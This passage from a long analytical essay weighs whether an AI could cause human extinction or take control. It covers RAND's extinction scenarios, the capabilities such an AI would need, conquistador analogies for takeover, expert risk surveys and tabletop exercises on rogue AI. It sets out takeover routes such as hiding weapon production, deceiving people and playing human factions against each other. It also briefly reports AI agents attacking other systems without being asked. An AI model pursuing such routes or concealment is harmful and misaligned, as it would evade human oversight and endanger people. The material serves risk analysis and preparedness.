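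The heating scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could disprove the hypothesis.

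It also says that AI's contribution is unclear, so the scenario that best passes RAND's test is the one in which AI has the least obvious role. The scenario barely resembles warfare, since the attacker would have to run a huge chemical industry in secret. Making 300 million tonnes would take 300 years at a million tonnes a year. To finish in ten years, the attacker would have to make 30 million tonnes a year without anyone working out what it was for.

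### The people an attack would miss

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. With a world population of 8.2 billion, even a disease that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,200.

Where the survivors live matters as much as how many there are, so those totals can be misleading. If one person in a million survived at random, a city of ten million would have ten survivors, who might never find one another. An island of 3,000 people that closed its harbour in time would still have families, skills and a food supply in one place.

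Isolated communities are the main obstacle because a disease, however lethal, kills only the people it reaches. If a disease killed everyone who caught it but one person in a thousand never did, 8.2 million people would survive, ten times as many as in Vermeer's example. News of the deaths would also lead more communities to cut themselves off. A disease that spread widely before anyone fell ill would give them less warning, but it would still miss places that had no visitors.

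An attacker would then have to hunt for the survivors. If it had 10,000 drones, each able to search ten square kilometres a day, they would need nearly four years to cover the world's land outside Antarctica once, while people moved and hid. The drones would also need electricity and repairs after most of the people who provide both had died. A million drones could cover the same area in two weeks, but only if the AI had the industry to build and supply them.

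The RAND team thought combining methods would make extinction more likely. For example, a disease might not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. But the attacker would then need working missiles and accurate information about the survivors, possibly after the missile crews were dead. The team added that a small, weakened population could die out later in a natural disaster.

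ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks disease might contribute to extinction in combination with other threats, but he calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several at once. Unlike the other methods, the greenhouse gases would make isolation useless, because an island that turned away ships would still heat up.

### Four things the AI would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. By October 2026, the evidence was much stronger for some of the four than for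 others.

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. There is no public case of an AI forming such an aim by itself and acting on it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed another company, but apparently only to pass a test.

Analysts disagree about whether an AI must have the goal of destroying humanity to do so. In 2003, Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole Earth into factories, killing people only because they are in the way. RAND's team says none of its scenarios could happen by accident, since the attacker would have to hunt down survivors or hide a vast industry. Both claims can be true. Bostrom's AI doesn't need to want anyone dead, but it needs enough power to rebuild the planet, and the example leaves out how it would get that power.

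Some evidence suggests that AI could gain control of physical systems. In AISI's tests, a model completed a simulated attack that included industrial control computers, though nobody was defending them. RAND has warned that a software update might one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI, but the world still produces far too few humanoid robots for that. No public test suggests that an AI could take over a nuclear arsenal or redirect a country's chemical industry.

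The evidence is strongest for persuasion, where AI has beaten the best people tested, at least in short conversations by text. An AI's ability to hide its activity is more doubtful. OpenAI was slow to grasp the importance of its agents' messages, but Hugging Face quickly noticed the attack on its systems. Neither case is much help in judging whether an AI could conceal a project that needed thousands of workers and several years.

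An AI's ability to survive without people is still conjecture. No AI has a physical base that runs without human labour, and the RAND report says that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. But an AI may not need this ability in every scenario. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for the heating scenario does not include survival without human maintainers, probably because the gases would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could therefore do without this ability in the heating scenario, but not in a pandemic that required it to pursue survivors.

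### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied that RAND had chosen the wrong test. People who seize power show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and rarely kill everyone they mean to rule. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had won control could then cause extinction by any method and over any period. It could order some of its subjects to kill the rest, or have a few of them build a weapon under a false pretext.

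This is a strong objection to using extinction as the first test. It also changes what RAND's fourth capability means, because an AI that ruled people could make them run the power stations while it built machines to replace them. It would need to survive without people only at the end. If it never chose to kill anyone, it would still have disempowered humanity, although under RAND's test the attack would have failed.

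But the reply still has to show that an AI could win control, and Rotterdam offers little evidence of that. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, with German troops already inside the country and a threat to bomb more cities. It shows how few deaths may be needed to make a government surrender when it is already losing to an army. An AI on rented servers would first have to reach a position like Germany's.

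Germany's occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because countries it had not conquered kept fighting. An AI that controlled only some countries would face the same danger. A worldwide takeover would be harder to achieve, but also harder to reverse, because no unconquered country would be left to help.

The claim that an AI could take its time assumes that its control would last. If a ruling AI had a 2 per cent chance of being overthrown each year, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century, so it would have reason to hurry or to make itself more secure. It might secure itself better than a human dictator could, since it would not grow old or need an heir. But while it depended on human workers, they could stop work, and it would need soldiers or machines to punish them.

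People in this debate also use "loss of control" to mean two things. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Observatory means something closer to sovereignty, with the AI in charge of a population. The first could happen while people still own every power station and command every army, so such an incident is only weak evidence that the second is possible.

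The Observatory also objects to RAND's method. It sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack, and doubts that anyone can predict what something much cleverer than people would do. The first objection is fair and follows from the study's design. The second applies to both sides, because anyone who cannot predict what a superintelligence would do also cannot be confident that it would win.

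The choice of test also affects policy. Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. That argument leaves out the risk of being ruled by an AI, which could be much more likely than extinction.

### Small forces that conquered empires

The case that an AI could win control from a weak starting position relies partly on history. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses three campaigns from the early sixteenth century to argue that taking over the world doesn't require more power than the rest of the world combined. If it did, an AI would have to start with a lot of power or gain it much faster than everyone else for a while.

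| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of several million people | The larger Inca empire, after a civil war | Rich states, some with more cannons than he had |
| Local help | 80,000–200,000 allied warriors in the final assault | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Allies won by exploiting local conflicts |
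| Help from epidemics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Took the capital in about two years | Complete Spanish dominance after about forty years | Took strategic ports in about seven years |

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better weapons and more skill in strategy and diplomacy. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, and at least 98 per cent of his army were local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might win similarly, by advising one human faction against another, and end up ruling through the people who had obeyed it.

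The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason for the Spanish victories. By one estimate he cites, smallpox killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to European diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. He writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the reading left his overall opinion unchanged.

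His best answer to Barnett is Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander, who was the only one of the conquerors to succeed without help from an epidemic. But Afonso wanted only ports and, unlike the others, didn't conquer an empire. His campaign is good evidence that a small, well-led force can seize key positions, but much weaker evidence that it can subdue everyone.

The analogy works best for recruitment. An AI could exploit existing hatreds, promise each side what it wanted and let people do most of the fighting. It would need to judge better than its opponents who would accept an offer, but it wouldn't need the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Like the conquerors, it would also have an advantage in an epidemic because it would be immune to the disease, as long as enough of its workers stayed healthy.

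The comparison with the Spanish conquests works less well for almost everything physical. Spanish soldiers could live off the land and seize an emperor themselves. An AI needs electricity and computers, which its opponents own at the start and can switch off. Pizarro could also copy what Cortés had done, while the Incas had no similar experience to warn them. Today, governments would hear of the first takeover within hours. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. That may be true, but the conquests are no evidence for it, since he explains them by the conquerors' previous experience.

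We also can't learn much from famous victories about how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo replies that he didn't pick rare successes from a long list of failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collects whole sets of events that might resemble an AI takeover. He offers the result as a starting point for readers to adjust, and history probably can't provide more than that.

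The history of the Americas supports part of each side's case. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. The survivors' descendants are alive today, as one would expect from RAND's reasoning about scattered populations. But indigenous peoples lost control of most of two continents, which is the outcome the Observatory says RAND should have tested.

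### From intelligence to power

The campaign group ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform any human, company or nation at any task. It infers that people would most likely lose any competition with such an AI, including a military one. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an AI that outperformed a nation at war would already have the equivalent of an army and the industry behind it. The disagreement is about whether intelligence could get an AI those things.

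In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They believe people can and should stay in control of AI too. As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, they reject the assumption that a more capable system is automatically more powerful. In their view, safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, because these affect what a capable system can do.

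Narayanan and Kapoor support this with an argument about speed. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and getting people to adopt them takes longer still. They say that where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators set the pace.

Physical work slows things down in the same way. Suppose a campaign needs one year of planning and nine years of building. An AI that plans a hundred times faster than people cuts the total from ten years to just over nine. To finish much sooner, it has to find a plan that needs less building, perhaps by using existing factories or weapons. People who expect a rapid takeover think a superintelligence would find such plans. Sceptics reply that it would first have to gain control of those factories and weapons from their owners.

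The comparison with electricity holds for an AI that depends on people's decisions. Such an AI cannot run a port until a port authority buys it, connects it to the cranes and trusts it enough to remove the human controllers, and people can refuse at any of those steps.

The argument that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, fails for attackers who don't ask permission. The hackers who used AI against Mexican government agencies didn't have to wait for those agencies to adopt it. War also weakens the institutions that normally slow adoption, as the rapid spread of AI-guided drones in Ukraine suggests. And unlike electricity, AI agents can pursue goals and leave messages for each other. OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for.

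*AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. That is logically right, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed could still hold, because even an unprecedented technology would be slowed by the time it takes to build power stations.

A harder problem for them is that institutions obstruct an AI only until they adopt it. If a grid operator has refused to buy an AI, the AI has to break in to disrupt the country's electricity. If the operator has used it for years to balance supply, it already has the passwords and the staff's trust, and the people who used to do the job may have retired. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* discusses a relevant distinction between decisive risks, which involve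 an abrupt catastrophe, and accumulative risks, which build up over time. RAND tested only the decisive kind. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice that something was wrong, but an AI that behaved well throughout would need to seize less by force each year.

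## How likely do experts think it is, and how good are their estimates?

None of the main expert surveys includes a question about how likely a war run by AI is. Respondents instead estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction by any means, including accidents and a gradual loss of control as well as attacks. The median answers range from 0.4 per cent to 25 per cent. People do disagree that much, but the surveys also used different questions and different groups of respondents.

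### What the surveys asked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, who co-wrote an account of it with the institute, 80 of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its results are mostly of historical interest. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the median answers.

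The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel several times a year, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's latest forecasts on this subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had the most respondents.

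| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts / superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, this century | 12% / 2% (medians) |
| The same people | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction this century | 3% / 0.4% (medians) |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording (medians) |
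| 272 AI experts (Delphi) | Late 2025 | A given AI risk causes catastrophe within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| AI experts on the standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI advances slowly, 10% if rapidly (medians) |

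The Delphi study comes closest to covering the state-run and small-group routes. One of its 24 risks, "weapons and cyberattacks", includes people deliberately using AI to write malware, design biological weapons or deploy autonomous ones. The experts put the chance of this risk causing a catastrophe above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

An event can count as a "catastrophe" in this study without mass death. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. MIT FutureTech's published severity scale also includes a lasting authoritarian takeover, and experts had to choose the highest level that any type of harm reached. The averages are means, so a few alarmed respondents can raise them a lot. If nine people say 2 per cent and one says 90, the mean is about 11 per cent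 and the median is 2.

The Delphi figures are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be 85 per cent. The experts may not have meant that, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could belong in two of them. The standing panel's estimates were much lower. Its median expert saw no more than a one-in-four chance that AI would kill even 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2031. The panel's question left out harms such as the collapse of democracy, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

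The panel's experts put the probability of such an event by 2050 at 62 per cent. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

Their answer for the much larger catastrophe in the table depended heavily on how fast AI advances. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the risk by 2100 is 10 per cent. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant, and the risk is 2 per cent. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 30 per cent chance and the slow one 70 per cent would get an overall risk of 4.4 per cent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2). Two people who agree on how dangerous very capable AI would be can therefore give different totals if they disagree about when it will arrive.

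The 59 safety leaders answered before attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers warned that the group was self-selected and likely to include people who had already chosen to devote their careers to the risk. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so the 25 per cent figure should not be read as the probability of extinction.

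AI Impacts tried to reach the whole field instead, but researchers could still decline. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that respondents received different versions of the question at random, and that every version produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. That is good evidence that small changes of wording didn't drive the result, but Dietterich's complaint applies to all the versions.

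### How far to trust expert judgement

Forecasters can show their skill on questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts from the 2022 tournament on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The participants underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

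Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had been more worried about extinction, but forecasters who did well on the questions were no more or less worried about humanity's survival than those who did badly. We therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimate to believe.

Part of the disagreement is about how hard people are to wipe out. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group's median for extinction or a similarly permanent collapse by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. When the question changed to more than 60 per cent of humanity dying within five years, the figures were 32 and 1 per cent. The sceptics' estimate rose about eightfold, as one would expect of people who share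 RAND's view that some survivors are likely, but the concerned group's was still 32 times as high.

Well-informed people have also revised their estimates substantially. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The article links such revisions to signs that AI models absorb human values from their training text, and that developers can correct mistakes from one model to the next.

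Ten months later Paul Christiano, until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, was much more pessimistic. He thought the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 per cent if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His estimate comes closest to covering an AI-run war, since his lectures discuss the advantages AI would have in hacking, persuasion, drones and new weapons. He had earlier put the overall chance of takeover at 22 per cent, whereas the newer figure assumes that developers don't slow down, though he hopes they will.

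### Comparing AI with past events

A forecaster can count how often similar events ended badly instead of asking for opinions. Freitas-Groff does this for superhuman AI over fifty years in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. His average extinction risk is about 0.005 per cent when he compares AI with threats such as asteroids and biological warfare, 4 per cent when he compares it with inventions that once looked threatening, and 7 per cent when he uses what happened to other species after a far more intelligent one appeared. Depending on how he combines these comparisons, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources people have now, so by this method disempowerment looks considerably more likely than extinction.

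The weakness is that the estimate depends on what the forecaster chooses to count. No threatening invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count would give a risk of zero. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical correction that amounts to starting with half an extinction in one imaginary case. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). The same history gives about 6 per cent if it is counted as seven broad categories of invention and about 0.6 per cent if it is counted as 80 separate inventions, which is roughly the range he reports.

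The estimate also depends on the averaging method. The 7 per cent for intelligent species is an ordinary weighted average. A geometric mean of the same figures, which is less affected by a few very high values, is 0.5 per cent.

Critics call arguing by comparison "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one comparison with another that suits it better. Freitas-Groff replies that making the comparisons at least shows what a high or low estimate depends on. For instance, the more people think AI would affect us as we have affected other animals, the more reason they have to worry.

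### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose the rogue route requires five steps: someone builds an AI able to run a war, the AI has hostile aims, it escapes control, its attacks work, and it keeps running long enough to finish. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

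The 50 per cent figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the result is 33 per cent, and if each has a 30 per cent chance, it is 0.24 per cent. The estimate will be too high if the forecaster leaves out a necessary step, and too low if they give each step the chance it would have in today's world. An AI that has already escaped human control is probably good at other things too, which makes the later steps more likely.

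When steps share a cause, multiplying their separate chances can make the whole sequence look too unlikely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extraordinarily capable. If it does, each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 per cent. If the steps were independent, it would be about 3 per cent.

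Repeated attempts also raise the total. Ten independent attempts with a 3 per cent chance each would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, though real attempts are rarely independent. In the example with a shared cause, repetition would raise the total to about 50 per cent at most, because an AI that lacks the ability will almost certainly keep failing. The estimate then depends on how likely AI is to have that ability.

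Having several routes to the same outcome has a smaller effect on the overall probability. If the state-run, small-group and rogue routes each had an independent 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9 per cent.

A critic can break the danger into five uncertain steps and conclude that it is remote, while an equally careful analyst can use the same five steps and reach a probability of 30 or 50 per cent. The calculation is useful for finding where they disagree, but it is a poor way to settle who is right.

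### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, many people outside the field heard such numbers for the first time. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Singh, 2026, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). Both men were talking about future systems, and Coxon said there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

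Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning some observation could prove it wrong. She told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that otherwise it resembles a religious argument. In the same report, Eric Xing, the computer scientist who doubts that AI could manage the laboratory work for a biological attack, said that laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

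Nate Soares replied that the exact method doesn't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination. This is the comparison with the chess program Stockfish again, but players can be certain of losing to Stockfish because it has a long record against strong opponents, and anyone can test the prediction by playing it. There is no such record for superintelligence, which has never been in a conflict with humanity. Predicting a loss without predicting the moves requires some other reason to think the opponent is stronger, and the two sides disagree about whether AI would be stronger in a physical conflict.

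Khlaaf's test is also hard to apply to a probability. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute someone who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance, since they gave survival a 90 per cent chance. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check the estimate. The figure can still be meaningful, since people insure houses against fires that will probably never happen, but insurers have records of thousands of fires and no comparable records exist for human extinction. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics.

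Other critics questioned the motives behind the warnings. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments "sci-fi" that helps the leading laboratories recruit certain kinds of people. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a similar point about customers, who may infer that anything so dangerous must be extraordinarily powerful.

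Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt, and said that senior people expressed the same fears in private. Big Technology agrees that it wasn't marketing, because talk of extinction encourages politicians to pause AI development just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. It adds that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career. The charge of self-interest therefore looks weak against Coxon's former employer and at most partly fair against individuals, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

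A better objection is that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields the disaster is supposed to come from. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, makes this point, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses it. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told CNN much the same about nuclear weapons. In the five-step example, AI researchers are well placed to judge whether someone will build such an AI, what aims it might have and whether it could escape, but they have no special insight into epidemics, gearboxes or sieges, which determine whether its attacks would work and how long it could keep going.

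### Observations that should change an estimate

The claim that AI could win such a war does become partly testable once it is divided into smaller claims.

| Question | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI replace laboratory skill? | In a large trial, novices with current models clearly outperform novices without them | Several large trials with successive models find little difference |
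| Can AI agents beat alert defenders? | Agents take over a network that skilled people are actively defending | Defenders keep stopping them as the models improve |
| Can a rogue AI stay out of reach? | Agents run for months on computers they obtained themselves while people try to stop them | Developers quickly catch agents that are trying hard to hide, in test after test |
| Can machines sustain themselves? | Robots repair and build other robots with very few human workers | Robots still need constant human repair in 2030, despite heavy investment |
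| Will governments hand over command? | An army lets AI set the plan for a real operation and keeps doing so | Armies try AI planners and return to human ones |

The more surprising a result would be if the danger weren't real, the more it should raise an estimate of the danger. Suppose someone puts the danger at 5 per cent, and thinks a certain result has a 40 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing the result should raise their estimate to about 17 per cent, and not seeing it should lower it to about 3.4 per cent. One year without such a result is therefore weak reassurance, though several predicted results in a row failing to appear would add up.

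If people say in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much, others can hold them to it. This applies to sceptics too, some of whom would have called the Hugging Face break-in science fiction a year before it happened. But no entry in the table tests Soares's claim that a superintelligence would find a method nobody has thought of, so someone whose estimate rests mainly on that claim could remain just as worried even if every test came out well.

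## How could such a campaign be detected and stopped?

Governments can prepare for an attack without agreeing on how likely it is. Researchers have used tabletop exercises to learn what officials would want to know and do in such a crisis. The exercise closest to the rogue route is RAND's "Robot Insurgency".

### An attack with no known author

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months and published the results in October 2025. Each two-hour run needed no preparation and had room for 10 to 16 participants. They played the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

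In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

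In the first turn, the best response to one possible attacker would have been wrong for another, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the players needed China's help quickly to lock down networks.

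Suppose the evidence pointed to China with 60 per cent confidence and to a rogue AI with 40 per cent. A president who acted on the more likely explanation would have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly confronting China, the country whose help was most needed. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because the players feared more attacks and so favoured more aggressive action.

They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

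RAND also reported that players doubted the government could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an attacker who controlled a robot's software might disable any switch that depended on it. But a switch that lets officials stop millions of cars would be a tempting target, and players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights.

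The players also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system. Most such experts work for private companies. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary phone and internet services, so the government would need another way to communicate. All four groups wanted backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing that both sides would set up before a crisis. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 might eventually serve that purpose. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

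Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. This pessimism is weak evidence about real rogue AIs, because the scenario gave the agents a worldwide presence before anyone could act against them. The exercise is also better evidence of what informed people would ask for than of what a president's advisers would do, because only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, and in the third run nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts.

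### Other crises and other gaps

In RAND's "Viral Uplift" exercise, which 119 people played over ten runs, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. Their recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or focus on particular threatening groups. They also had to judge where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

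*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer received government funding, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. The government then loses the leverage it had through FlowGPT's developer.

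The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. In "Robot Insurgency", the deaths in Los Angeles make it immediately clear that there is a crisis. A campaign that began with a gradual rise in cybercrime might get further before anyone treated it as an emergency.

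In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise, held in July 2026, members of two congressional committees played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing, the attacker. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in 2027, with China quarantining Taiwan and trying to delay American forces. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent.

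The American players set up their defences first. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then added attacks on the commercial software that connects ports with shippers, and finally on undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo. By that point it was corrupting the information people used to make decisions, as well as disrupting equipment.

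The rules favoured an attacker who moved second. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on each of the ten targets. The attacker could then put six on each of five targets and win all five. The defender would need 28 tokens on every target, or 280 in total, to be safe against an attacker who might put all 30 on one. If the defender could see the attack before placing its tokens, 28 would be enough.

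The game was useful because it exposed gaps in the players' defenses that they might not have noticed if the attacker had followed a fixed script. CSIS goes too far in saying that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can imitate Beijing. No Chinese commanders played the same game for comparison, and any competent player would attack undefended targets under these rules.

Games like these can reveal which decisions people struggle with and what information they need. They can't show how likely an attack is, because the organisers decide what the attacker can do and how far the attack has already spread. RAND's Rich Girven says its series aims to improve preparedness rather than make predictions.

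Organisers sometimes overlook this limit. NTI's main takeaway from its Munich exercise was that AI-assisted biological attacks are "a plausible near-term risk", but the scenario assumed that such an attack had already succeeded. The participants' opinions are still worth knowing, as answers to an expert survey would be.

The US Army held a similar discussion with executives from 14 technology companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. In the scenario, an enemy's AI kept adapting its attacks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Afterwards, the Army began considering giving its own defensive agents more freedom in wartime, and it plans to buy some of the tools discussed in the exercise. The game is not evidence that real attacks will be that fast, because their speed was part of its premise, though there may be other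 good reasons for both decisions.

A game is more informative when the organisers change one condition and keep the rest the same. RAND has suggested giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If those players made better decisions than earlier ones, the difference would help show how much attribution (identifying the attacker) is worth.

### Three last resorts

In the second turn of "Robot Insurgency", every group wanted a way to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which RAND published a month after its report on the exercise, examined three of the most extreme possibilities.

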